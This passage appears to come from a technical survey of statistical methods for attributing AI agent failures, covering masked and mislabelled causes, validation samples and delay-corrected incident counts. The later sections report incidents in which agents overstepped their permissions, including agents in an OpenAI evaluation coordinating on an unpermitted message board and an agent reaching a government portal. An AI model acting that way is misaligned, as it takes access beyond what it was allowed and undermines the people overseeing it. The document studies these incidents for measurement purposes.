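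Some failures are hard to attribute because the logs are incomplete. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed, because the logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete traces. An AI agent that searched these traces found the responsible component in 65.9% of failures and the responsible step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system description, it found the step in only 17%.

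A competing-risks analysis needs the type of failure more than the step where it occurred, but there is less evidence on how accurately judges identify the type. Bi, Gao and colleagues (*Diagnosing with Insights*, 2026) injected ten types of failure into successful runs and kept 303 runs that failed as a result. A plain language-model judge, either GPT-4o or GPT-5.1, named the right type in 18–21% of them. Their tool AgentScope, which checks for each type separately, reached 42–46% with the same models. However, a diagnosis counted as correct if any of the types it listed was right, so the tool's accuracy with a single label per run could be lower.

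The benchmarks also define the right answer differently. Suppose a booking agent misreads a date at step 2, a second agent that should check the date misses the mistake at step 4, and the system buys the wrong ticket at step 5. Under the Who&When rule, the decisive step is step 2. Chen and colleagues would choose step 4, because the failure was avoidable until the checker missed it. Bi and colleagues look for the fault that best explains the bad outcome, which could be at step 5. If these steps involved different failure mechanisms, the choice of rule would also change the cause label.

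In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude reread 88 of the Who&When failures and look for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. This fault came before the labelled step in 37 runs, at the same step in 40 and after it in 11. When the fault came earlier, the plan or the list of facts usually contained the error already, and the agents acted on it at the labelled step. When the fault came later, the agents had mostly repaired the labelled error and then failed because of another one. The paper reports no check of Claude's agreement with human annotators. The 37 runs therefore show how much the labelled cause depends on the annotator and the definition, but they don't measure how many of the original labels are wrong.

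In 34 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues read from two collections, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so there was no single cause to find. A label for the symptom doesn't identify the cause either. Wang and colleagues gave the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs, of which 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a made-up fact or result, and the rest in three other ways.

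Using a simple text search, they also found a serious labelling problem. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had cut off the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Who&When attributes 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. Being cut off by a provider's filter is a separate kind of ending, but anyone who estimated hazards from the published labels would count these runs as agent errors.

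Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that a failure can have several valid attributions. They asked three experts to mark every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and scores a model on how well it reproduces the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 out of 1 on runs from the automatically assembled teams, where random guessing scores 0.31, and 0.44 on runs from the hand-crafted team, where guessing scores 0.13.

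In and colleagues conclude that models looked poor at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. Accepting several answers may assess the models more fairly, but a competing-risks analysis still needs one cause per run. If two of three experts blame the tool, an analyst could count the failure as two-thirds of a tool error. The counts would still sum to the number of failures, but the share of experts who blame the tool is not the probability that the tool was the cause.

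Coders of incident reports disagree too. In Bouke's audit, a second coder reread all 22 incident reports without seeing the first coder's answers. The two agreed on 77% of the reports about whether the agent stopped safely, and on 55% about whether the task was feasible within the agent's permissions. Cohen's kappa adjusts such figures for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

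For feasibility, chance would give agreement of about 33%, so κ = (0.55 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.33. For safe stopping, κ was 0.62. Almost all the disagreements about feasibility were between a definite answer and "unknown", so the coders mostly disagreed about whether the report masked the answer rather than what the answer was.

### The likelihood for a masked cause

Suppose an evaluator has 100 failed runs of the booking agent. Labellers attribute 40 to tool error and 20 to misgeneralization, and cannot decide between the two for the other 40. The likelihood can include the runs with an undecided cause, and discarding them would understate the total hazard because they also failed.

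A failure at step t with a known cause k contributes S(t − 1) × hₖ(t), the probability of getting through the earlier steps and then failing by that cause. If the record narrows the cause only to a candidate set g, the contribution is a sum over the causes in g:

S(t − 1) × Σ hₖ(t) × P(g | k, t).

Here P(g | k, t) is the probability that a failure from cause k at step t leaves a record with exactly the candidates in g. Analysts usually don't know these probabilities, so they often assume symmetry, meaning that P(g | k, t) is the same for every cause k in g. This probability is then a constant factor that doesn't affect which hazards fit best, so analysts can drop it, and the contribution reduces to S(t − 1) × Σ hₖ(t).

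Under symmetry, we split each masked failure among its candidate causes in proportion to their hazards at that step. In the 200 runs, tool error has a hazard of 10% at both steps, while misgeneralization has a hazard of 5% at step 1 and 10% at step 2. A masked failure therefore counts as two-thirds of a tool error at step 1 and half of one at step 2.

The difficulty is that the hazards are what the analyst is trying to estimate. The EM algorithm (short for expectation–maximization) solves this by repetition:

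1. Start with a guess at the hazards.
2. Divide each masked failure among its candidates in proportion to the current hazards.
3. Recalculate each hazard by adding these fractions to the labelled failures and dividing by the number of runs at risk.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the hazards stop changing.

If we ignore the step numbers and start with an even split, the 40 masked failures out of the 100 divide 20:20, which gives totals of 60 tool errors and 40 misgeneralizations. The next pass divides them 24:16, for totals of 64 and 36, and the one after that gives 65.6 and 34.4. The totals settle at 66.7 and 33.3, the same 2:1 ratio as among the labelled failures.

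### When some causes are easier to recognise

Symmetry is doubtful here. An error message often gives a tool error away, while recognising misgeneralization means judging what goal the agent was pursuing. Suppose the labellers are unable to classify 20% of tool errors and 60% of misgeneralizations. The same records then imply an even split:

| Assumption | Cause | True number | Masked | Labelled |
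|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric masking (40% of each) | Tool error | 66.7 | 26.7 | 40 |
| | Misgeneralization | 33.3 | 13.3 | 20 |
| Unequal masking (20% and 60%) | Tool error | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| | Misgeneralization | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Both assumptions fit the data exactly, so no statistical test on these records can distinguish between them. Without any assumption about masking, the share of tool errors could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

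Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found unequal masking when they studied how malicious content had reached agents in logs from ActBench, an agent-safety benchmark. They could locate an agent's first exposure in 96.7% of cases when the content came in a service's response, but in only 69.3% when it came through local files, memory or tool descriptions. The second figure was just below the 70% minimum they had set before looking at the outcomes, which was one reason they drew no conclusion about which route was more dangerous.

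Other information in the log can make the assumption more plausible. Bakoyannis and colleagues assume that causes are missing at random, which means that masking may depend on anything recorded about the failure but not on the cause as well:

P(R = 1 | C, W) = P(R = 1 | W).

R is 1 if the record gives the cause, and W contains the time of the failure and the covariates. W can include auxiliary covariates, which have no place in the hazard model itself but help to explain the masking. For the booking agent, one might be whether the log contains an unclear reply from the booking service:

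| Unclear reply? | Labelled tool error | Labelled misgeneralization | Masked | Estimated tool errors among masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 36 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| No | 4 | 16 | 30 | 6 |

Tool errors make up 90% of the labelled failures with an unclear reply and 20% of those without one. If the same percentages hold for the masked failures, 15 of the 40 are tool errors, and the totals become 55 and 45. The first estimate of 67:33 overstated the share of tool errors because most of the masked failures had no unclear reply.

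With more covariates, Bakoyannis and colleagues fit a regression to the labelled failures and use it to predict the probability of each cause for each masked failure. They then divide each masked failure among the causes in proportion to those probabilities. Multiple imputation instead uses the same probabilities to assign each masked failure a cause at random, repeats this, and combines the results. Dividing the failures avoids the extra noise from the random draws.

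### Doubly robust weighting

A regression that predicts the cause can be wrong. An analyst could instead model the masking and give more weight to labelled failures of the kinds that often lack a label, much as censoring weights do for interrupted runs. Doubly robust weighting combines the two models. For tool errors, the estimated number is the sum over all failures of

RY/π + (1 − R/π)m.

Y is 1 for a tool error and 0 otherwise, π is the predicted probability that the record gives the cause, and m is the predicted probability of a tool error. Masked failures have R = 0, so they contribute only m.

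In the example, the correct values of π are 80% with an unclear reply and 40% without, and those of m are 90% and 20%. Suppose a poor model ignores the reply and uses averages of 60% for π and 66.7% for m:

| Model of masking (π) | Model of cause (m) | Estimated tool errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 55 |
| Correct | Ignores the reply | 55 |
| Ignores the reply | Correct | 55 |
| Ignores the reply | Ignores the reply | 66.7 |

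In large samples, the doubly robust estimate is right if either model is right. If both are wrong, it gives the same answer as assuming symmetric masking. The method is less accurate in small samples. In simulations by Bakoyannis and colleagues, counting fractions gave better estimates of regression coefficients.

Neither method helps if masking depends on the cause even among failures with the same recorded features. For example, labellers might miss the subtlest misgeneralizations whether or not the log contains an unclear reply. Robustness intervals, proposed in 2025, address this problem by reporting a range of results for departures from the missing-at-random assumption instead of a single estimate.

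An analyst can calculate a simple interval of this kind by hand for the 100 failures. Let δ be the odds that a masked failure is a misgeneralization, divided by the same odds for a labelled failure. The labelled odds are 20:40, or 0.5. If δ = 1, tool errors make up 66.7% of all failures, as under symmetry. If δ = 2, the masked failures split evenly and the share falls to 60%. If δ = 0.5, it rises to 72%. An analyst who considers values of δ from 0.5 to 2 plausible would report 60–72%, or roughly 47–83% after allowing for sampling error in 100 independent failures. The even split from unequal masking corresponds to δ = 6, so a sensitivity analysis can exclude the true value of δ if its range is too narrow.

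### Correcting wrong labels

A wrong label can do more harm than a blank one because analysts can't tell from the record that there is a problem. If they know how often each cause is mislabelled, they can correct for the error. *Impact of and Correction for Outcome Misclassification in Cumulative Incidence Estimation* (Bakoyannis and Yiannoutsos, 2015) gives the method for two causes.

Let a be the probability that a tool error gets the label "misgeneralization", and b the probability of the opposite mistake. F₁ and F₂ are the true cumulative incidences of tool error and misgeneralization, and L₁ and L₂ are the incidences calculated from the labels. The runs labelled as tool errors consist of the tool errors with correct labels and the misgeneralizations with wrong ones, so

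L₁ = (1 − a)F₁ + bF₂

L₂ = aF₁ + (1 − b)F₂.

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − b and the second by b, then subtracting, removes F₂ and leaves (1 − b)L₁ − bL₂ = (1 − a − b)F₁. The corrected incidences are therefore

F₁ = [(1 − b)L₁ − bL₂]/(1 − a − b)

F₂ = [(1 − a)L₂ − aL₁]/(1 − a − b).

In matrix form, L = MF and F = M⁻¹L, where each column of M shows how the failures of one cause divide among the labels. This form extends to more than two endings. For instance, an evaluator could include success as a third, because a misuse run can look like a successful one.

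Suppose that labellers of the 200 runs mistake 20% of tool errors for misgeneralizations and 10% of misgeneralizations for tool errors. The cumulative incidences become:

| By step | True tool error | True misgeneralization | Labelled tool error | Labelled misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 12.5% | 15.25% | 14.75% |
| 3 | 22% | 17% | 19.3% | 19.7% |

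By step 3 the order in the recorded labels has reversed, with misgeneralization at 19.7% and tool error at 19.3%, so an engineer would work on the wrong problem first. The correction restores the true values, which are (0.9 × 19.3 − 0.1 × 19.7)/0.7 = 22% for tool error and (0.8 × 19.7 − 0.2 × 19.3)/0.7 = 17% for misgeneralization.

Wrong labels can also reverse the apparent effect of a safeguard. The retry check raised the true incidence of misgeneralization from 17% to 18.2%. With these labelling errors, the incidence would seem to fall from 19.7% to 18.7%, because fewer tool errors would be mislabelled as misgeneralization.

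If labellers sometimes record cause A as cause B but never B as A, they will understate the incidence of A and overstate that of B. Clinics treating HIV patients in poorer countries often record patients who have died as having left care, which raises the apparent incidence of leaving. Similarly, labellers who choose "tool error" whenever they see an error message will overstate tool errors. If labellers make mistakes in both directions, the direction of the bias depends on both error rates and the true incidence of both causes.

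Bakoyannis and Yiannoutsos simulated 45 combinations of hazards and error rates, with error rates of up to 30%. The estimated incidence of the event of interest was 7–38% too high in relative terms when only the competing event was mislabelled, and 10–30% too low when only the event of interest was mislabelled. Correcting for the mislabelling brought the estimates to within about 1% of the true values, but the correction used the true error rates, which an evaluator would have to estimate.

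The correction requires a + b to be less than 1. At a + b = 1, a tool error and a misgeneralization are equally likely to get the label "tool error", so the labels contain no information about the cause. The correction also magnifies chance variation, and does so more as a + b approaches 1. In the example, switching one run's label changes each uncorrected incidence by 0.5 percentage points and each corrected one by 0.71.

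The method also assumes that the error rates stay the same over time, which may not hold if long runs are harder to label than short ones. Chance can make the corrected curve dip, although a cumulative incidence cannot fall. Bakoyannis and Yiannoutsos correct this by replacing each value on the curve with the highest value reached so far.

When the error rates are unknown, an analyst can try a range of values, excluding any that would make a corrected incidence negative. For the 200 runs, a must be below 19.7/39, or 50.5%, and b below 19.3/39, or 49.5%, where 39% is the total incidence of the two failures. Within these limits, tool errors are the more common failure whenever a exceeds b by more than about one percentage point. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on which cause the labellers mistake more often. Assuming 10% for both rates would give corrected figures of 19.25% for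 tool errors and 19.75% for the other failure, still in the wrong order.

### Validation samples

An evaluator can estimate the error rates by taking a random subset of failures, called a validation sample, and establishing their causes by a better method. A sample of only the cases that looked suspicious would overstate the error rates. Medical researchers do something similar for masked causes. In the East African HIV study that Bakoyannis and colleagues describe, staff search the community for a small subset of the patients lost to follow-up and find out whether they have died, because tracing everyone would be too expensive.

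The sample can give two kinds of rate. One is the error rate among failures with a given true cause, such as the 20% of tool errors that get the wrong label. The other is the proportion of correct labels among failures with a given label. In the 200 runs, 17.6 of the 19.3 percentage points labelled as tool errors are correct, or 91%. For misgeneralizations, 15.3 of the 19.7 points are correct, or 78%. Either kind of rate can be used to recover the true incidences, but the second depends on how common each cause is. After the retry check, only 84% of the "tool error" labels would be correct, even if the labellers worked as before. Error rates by true cause are therefore better to use on another version of the agent, provided its failures are no harder to classify.

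Small validation samples leave the misclassification rates very uncertain. If labellers misclassified 8 of 40 known tool errors, the 95% interval for a is roughly 8–32%. With b fixed at 10%, the corrected incidence of tool error in the 200 runs could then range from 18.8% to 26.6%, and that of misgeneralization from 20.2% down to 12.4%, so it would be unclear which cause is more common. A bootstrap should therefore redraw the validation sample as well as the tasks.

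The better method for AI agents is not obvious. Human experts with complete traces are one option. The Who&When experts needed about 27 minutes per failed run, so checking all 72 failures among the 200 runs would take roughly 33 hours. Experts also disagree, and when Chen and colleagues' annotators worked independently, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step.

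Another option is to inject known faults. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, has 12,326 labels from runs that its developers replayed up to a chosen step and then continued with one injected error. The cause is then certain, but injected errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Jin and colleagues' method located 91.4% of the errors in Who&When Pro, compared with 27–45% in Who&When and TraceElephant. They had trained it on other runs from Who&When Pro, which may account for part of the difference. An evaluator who applied error rates from injected faults to natural failures would probably correct too little for wrong labels.

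The third option is to remove the suspected cause and run the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that claims about why an agent failed need this kind of evidence, because a finished transcript doesn't show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. In their proposal, researchers restore the state a run had reached partway through, change only the history the agent sees (for example, by correcting an earlier error), and let the run continue. The continuation can vary by chance, so they usually need to repeat it with and without the change. When Chen and colleagues let an attribution method rerun the system from suspect steps, its accuracy at identifying the responsible step rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%, so rerunning doesn't remove the difficulty of choosing what to test.

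### Agreement among AI judges

A cheaper check is to have several language models label the same failures, but their agreement measures consistency, not accuracy. Two models that each choose correctly between tool error and misgeneralization in 80% of failures can agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of the failures. They agree on 60% if they never mislabel the same failure, 68% if their mistakes are independent, and 100% if they make the same mistakes.

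AI judges are likely to share mistakes because they may have learned from similar data and often read the same incomplete log. A study by In and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model disagreed much less than answers from different models, so asking one model three times mainly shows how consistent its answers are. In the hand-crafted runs, the best single model scored 0.44 at ranking faulty steps, and the best combination of different models scored 0.50. This is a reason to use several models, but their agreement still cannot replace a validation sample.

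Agreement is even less informative if one judge can see the other's answer. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's study of ActBench, fixed rules labelled how the malicious content had arrived. A language model then checked 50 of the labels and agreed with all of them, but it could see each label when it made its judgement. A useful check would hide the existing label and compare both answers with an independently established cause.

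The same problem can affect reruns. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position of the random-number generator, so all five copies of a state had the same sequence of tool failures, which often differed from the original run's. Comparing the copies only with one another would therefore not have revealed the fault. Restoring the generator's position removed all the differences.

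## Incident databases: counts without a population at risk

The 72 failures came from a known population of 200 booking runs. The other 128 runs succeeded, used up the budget or broke off in the outage, and the analyst needs them to define the risk set and estimate the hazard. An incident database would contain, at best, the 72 failures, so the analyst would have no denominator for a failure rate even if every cause label were correct.

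### How incidents enter the databases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. On 13 October 2025, the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor sorts news articles into clusters. It also covers hazards, in which AI could have caused harm but did not.

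Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined these two sources with AIAAIC, a third public collection. They removed the monitor's hazards, merged duplicates and treated later lawsuits as part of the original incident. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to 6 September 2026, with 6,129 from the monitor and 2,872 from the other two collections.

The Agent Incident Registry is much smaller and stricter. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates. Each record needs a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source. They also excluded deepfakes, audits of biased output, and prompts that merely trick a chatbot into producing forbidden text.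 A malware campaign with thousands of victims and the deletion of a single database each count as one record.

These rules affect the mix of causes. Misuse accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents and failures of the AI system itself for 13%. Among the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, misuse accounts for 8% and system failures for 30%. Much of the difference arises because no source names an organisation that provided or deployed the AI in 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents. An insurer who studied only incidents at listed companies would conclude that misuse is a minor problem.

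How an incident becomes public can also create a false pattern. In the part of the registry that covers generative systems acting on their own output, real harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. This gap is not evidence that autonomy increases harm, because most of the records about assistants are vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, which seldom involve a victim. Among attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary, harm occurred in 6 of 7 records about assistants and 30 of 33 about fully autonomous systems. Seven records are far too few to prove that autonomy makes no difference.

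### From a failure to a record

A failure has to cause harm before most databases will accept it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from one decision as

P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H],

where F is a failure, H is harm, A is the level of automation and S is the size of the loss. The middle term is the probability that a failure turns into harm. If a clerk at the travel company approves every booking, most double orders never go through. A second company could run the same agent without a clerk and produce many more incidents, although the agent fails equally often at both.

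After the harm, someone has to notice it, trace it to an AI agent and publish it in a place where the database's editors or software will find it. Suppose that in one year, agents at many companies cause 200 harmful misuse events and 800 harmful tool errors:

| Stage | Misuse | Tool error |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 200 | 800 |
| Someone notices | 150 (75%) | 400 (50%) |
| Someone traces it to an agent | 120 (80%) | 100 (25%) |
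| A report enters the database | 60 (50%) | 40 (40%) |

Refund fraud has a victim who complains and perhaps a police file, while a double booking may look like a clerical mistake, and the company has little reason to report it. The companies in Allmendinger and colleagues' study reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their own securities filings. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news tend to favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse harm. A steady trickle of double bookings is slow, diffuse harm.

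Multiplying the percentages gives a reporting probability of 0.30 for misuse and 0.05 for tool error. The expected number of reports of cause k is then

Nₖ = Eₖ × hₖ × rₖ.

Here Eₖ is the exposure, hₖ is the average hazard per unit of exposure over the period, and rₖ is the probability that an event enters the database. If 20,000 malicious requests produced the 200 misuse events, the equation gives 20,000 × 1% × 0.30 = 60. But 20,000 × 6% × 0.05 is also 60, and so is 120,000 × 1% × 0.05. The count determines only the product of the three factors, so if it doubles next year, any one of them could have doubled.

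With an outside estimate of rₖ, an analyst can estimate the number of events by dividing the number of reports by rₖ. The 60 misuse reports imply 60/0.30 = 200 events, and the 40 tool-error reports imply 40/0.05 = 800. Misuse therefore makes up 60% of the reports but only 20% of the estimated events.

Counts alone are informative in two special cases. If every cause had the same reporting probability, each cause's share of reports would match its share of events. If exposure and reporting for one cause stayed constant over time, the trend in its reports would follow the trend in its hazard. Neither condition is likely to hold for AI agents, because some of their failures are much more visible than others and their use is growing quickly.

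An analyst who doesn't know the reporting probabilities can still calculate how much they would have to differ to change a conclusion. With 60 misuse reports and 40 tool-error reports, tool errors are the more common cause if a misuse event is more than 1.5 times as likely to enter the database as a tool error. In the example, it is six times as likely. The calculation needs only the ratio of the two probabilities, which is easier to judge than either probability alone.

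### Different exposures for different causes

Tool errors can occur only when an agent calls a tool, so the natural exposure is the number of calls. For misuse, it is the number of malicious requests. Suppose the agents carried out 400,000 runs with 4 million tool calls:

| Cause | Events | Opportunities | Per opportunity | Per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 200 | 20,000 malicious requests | 1% | 0.05% |
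| Tool error | 800 | 4,000,000 tool calls | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Misuse is 50 times as likely as tool error per opportunity, but tool errors are four times as common per run. Per-opportunity rates help an engineer judge how well the agent resists malicious requests, and per-run rates help a company decide where to expect losses.

Using one denominator for both tool errors and misuse can produce false trends. If a new version makes twice as many calls per run and each call is as reliable as before, tool errors double to 1,600 and their reports rise from 40 to 80. The error rate per run doubles even though no tool has become less reliable. Misuse, still at 60 reports, falls from 60% of the database to 43%, so it seems to be declining. However, hazards per call and per malicious request can't be added together, so the analyst has to convert both to a common unit, such as runs, to get a total hazard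 for a competing-risks model.

Malicious requests are hard to count because a provider can count only those it recognises. The number of users is a common substitute, but using it assumes that the proportion with bad intentions stays the same. For misgeneralization, the ideal measure of exposure would be the number of times an agent met a situation unlike those in its training, but there is no obvious way to count these.

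### Late reports

The 30 interrupted booking runs were right-censored, so they still counted in the risk set for two steps. An incident that nobody has reported yet is right-truncated, meaning it is absent from the database and cannot be counted in a risk set at all. For example, the Agent Incident Registry stops at 5 September 2026, so its total for 2026 omits events from that year that became public later.

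The delay can include time before detection and time between detection and disclosure. In one of the cases Bouke audited, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. The developer detected this 54 days later and disclosed it 44 days after that. For incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' collection that have both a date when the harm began and a date in the database, the median gap between the two was 117 days, and for a quarter of them it was at least 485 days.

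If causes differ in their delays, the recent mix of causes is wrong even when the long-run mix is right. Let G(a) be the proportion of eventual reports that have arrived when an incident is a days old. If delays follow an exponential distribution with mean m, then

G(a) = 1 − exp(−a/m).

Suppose tool errors take 170 days to report on average and misuse takes 60, and that equal numbers of each will eventually be reported:

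| Age of incidents | Tool errors reported so far | Misuse reported so far | Apparent share of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16% | 39% | 71% |
| 90 days | 41% | 78% | 65% |
| 180 days | 65% | 95% | 59% |
| 365 days | 88% | 99.8% | 53% |

The true share is 50% at every age. A plot of causes by month would show misuse's share rising in the most recent months, and a plot made a year later would show the same rise in what were then the most recent months.

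Nowcasting corrects for reporting delay by dividing each count by G(a), the fraction of incidents reported within a days. If the database contains 41 tool errors from 90 days ago and G(90) is 0.41, the estimate is 41/0.41, or 100. The correction becomes unstable for recent incidents. At 30 days, one extra report of a tool error raises the estimate by about six.

The delays are also truncated. An incident that is now 90 days old can be in the data only if it was reported within 90 days. Among incidents of that age, the recorded delays would average 41 days for tool errors and 34 for misuse, so an analyst could easily miss that the true averages are 170 and 60. The correction is for a report that arrived after d days, from an incident that is now a days old, to contribute g(d)/G(a) to the likelihood, where g is the density of the delay. This ratio is the density of the delay given that it was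 short enough to be observed.

The nowcast also depends on the shape of the delay distribution. Abraham and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution, which allows a few very long delays, fitted their data better than an exponential one. The recorded delays for autonomous vehicle incidents averaged 170 days, but the fitted log-normal curve, if its parameters are in days, has a median of only 17. Under that curve, 74% of reports arrive within 90 days, compared with 41% under an exponential curve with a mean of 170 days. The nowcast would therefore multiply the count of 90-day-old incidents by 1.4 using the log-normal curve and by 2.4 using the exponential.

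Nowcasting recovers only reports that will arrive eventually. If the company permanently conceals an incident, rₖ falls, and no delay model can recover the missing report.

### Deepfakes and the public-health pipeline

Abraham and colleagues borrow methods that public-health agencies have long used to act on late and incomplete case counts. Their pipeline applies a nowcast, adjusts for exposure, and then uses an index of public attention to remove reports that come from media interest. A statistical method finds the dates when the adjusted series changes level. The pipeline then assigns the series to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

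Abraham and colleagues adjusted counts of 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 for exposure and media attention. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers measured exposure by the stars that GitHub users had given eight deepfake programs, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. They measured media attention by Google searches for "deepfake". Incidents were rare until 2022 and surged in 2023, but the adjusted series jumps in March 2022 and stays 0.43 standard deviations above its average for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the underlying risk changed a year before the change showed in the raw counts. The jump also appeared with half-lives of 6 and 12 months.

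That conclusion depends on how they defined risk. The model for the expected number of incidents in month t is

log(expected) = α + β₁t + β₂t² + β₃ × media + log(exposure),

and the "excess risk" is log(observed) − log(expected). The expected count already contains a smooth curve in time, so the excess measures how far a month departs from that curve. If deepfake incidents per star had risen steadily along the curve, the excess would have stayed at zero throughout. The time terms can also absorb much of the effect of changing the half-life, which makes the agreement between half-lives less reassuring than it looks.

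Stars are a weak measure of use because people can star a tool without making a deepfake with it, and they miss commercial tools. When the series is divided more finely, the last eight months average 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any period, but the adjusted signal is back near its average because the exposure index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or the exposure index had merely grown faster than the incident count. They classify the period since March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated" under their six-phase rules but "endemic unmitigated" under a simpler version. They prefer the second label because they found no measure that had reduced the risk structurally.

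The delay correction also has a problem, because the recorded delays cover only incidents already in the database. In the deepfake data, incidents after 2021 had a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days, and 97.7% entered the database within four months. These figures leave out the slowest reports on events from 2024 and 2025, which could not have been entered yet.

Abraham and colleagues judge their pipeline, and others that rely on models in the same way, inadequate for determining risk. Their main evidence is a test on autonomous vehicles, in which phases based on the AI Incident Database agreed with phases based on mandatory collision reports hardly more often than chance. They recommend that expert panels decide on the phase, using the models as one input. The public takes such decisions seriously. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database said in a blog post that deepfake fraud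 had become "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* reported the post as the finding of a study.

### A ratio from inside one incident

The 22 incident reports in Bouke's audit are more detailed than most database entries, but they also lack a population at risk. Twelve of the incidents happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and only one in ordinary deployment, which probably reflects where developers look more than where agents overstep their limits. Bouke also checked whether each agent could have completed its task within its permissions. In six incidents it could not, and for another nine the reports don't include this information.

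Some of the developers blame impossible tasks for incidents. But six out of 22 is a share of incidents, and the risk of an incident on an impossible task also depends on how many such tasks did not lead to one.

In one case the developer published enough to make a comparison. During an OpenAI evaluation of 898 tasks, agents coordinated on an improvised message board that was outside their permitted scope. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Bouke divides the share of never-solved tasks that came up on the board by the share of the other 700 that did:

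(0.93/198)/(0.07/700) ≈ 47.

The ratio between the two groups' discussion rates doesn't depend on how many tasks the agents discussed. If they discussed 100, for instance, that included 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks (47%) and 7 of the 700 others (1%).

The calculation assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks. Because the developer rounded the 93%, the ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51. Treating the ratio as the effect of impossibility also assumes that tasks no model has solved are impossible, when they may only be very hard.

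The figure of 47 also can't be read as a ratio of hazards, as Bouke points out, because OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts on each task. Agents that cannot solve a task probably keep trying for longer, so they have more chances to turn to the board. If the never-solved tasks took ten times as many attempts, the ratio per attempt would be about 5. The direction of the difference is hard to explain away, but its size depends on the number of attempts, which only OpenAI could count.

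### Building a denominator from outside

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted a frontier AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. They built an incident index from four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, enforcement figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, and lawsuits. Their usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily messages, the volume of text that models processed, and companies' spending on model access, which has double weight. They set each series to 1 in 2023 where data exist.

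By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of the 2023 level. Removing any one series gives a figure between 11% and 31%. The rate still falls when any two series are removed, except in one combination that had hardly any data for 2023. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that the technology is becoming more reliable per unit of use, though they call the result directional and note that it rests on three annual points.

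Dividing reports by exposure in the count equation leaves h × r, so the fall could come from the hazard h, the fraction of incidents reported r, or both. If the hazard had not changed, the fraction reported would have had to fall to a fifth of its former level. That is quite plausible for the parts of the index that depend on journalists and volunteers, who could hardly have kept up with a nineteenfold increase in use. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention.

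The enforcement figures have the opposite problem. They rise when detection improves, because they include accounts that a company banned before any harm occurred. The only comparison within a single company divides OpenAI's moderation actions by its daily messages, and that ratio fell by only 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. When Trout and colleagues instead divided entries in the AI Incident Database by companies' spending on models, the ratio fell by 91% in two years. The choice of numerator and denominator therefore seems to matter a great deal. Leaving out one series at a time doesn't test for a bias that several series share.

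The index has a more basic defect for competing risks because it combines causes. Accounts are usually banned for misuse, a lawsuit may be about copyright, and a database entry can involve any kind of failure. The total could therefore fall even while the hazard for one cause rises.

Mengesha and colleagues avoid this by estimating harm and exposure separately for one narrowly defined event at a time. They use direct measurements where available, then combinations of partial sources, and expert estimates as a last resort. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or if they can't agree, the analyst must not give an estimate. When exposure grows but harm per unit of exposure does not, they call the trend "mitigating". Taken at face value, Trout and colleagues' result would belong in this category.

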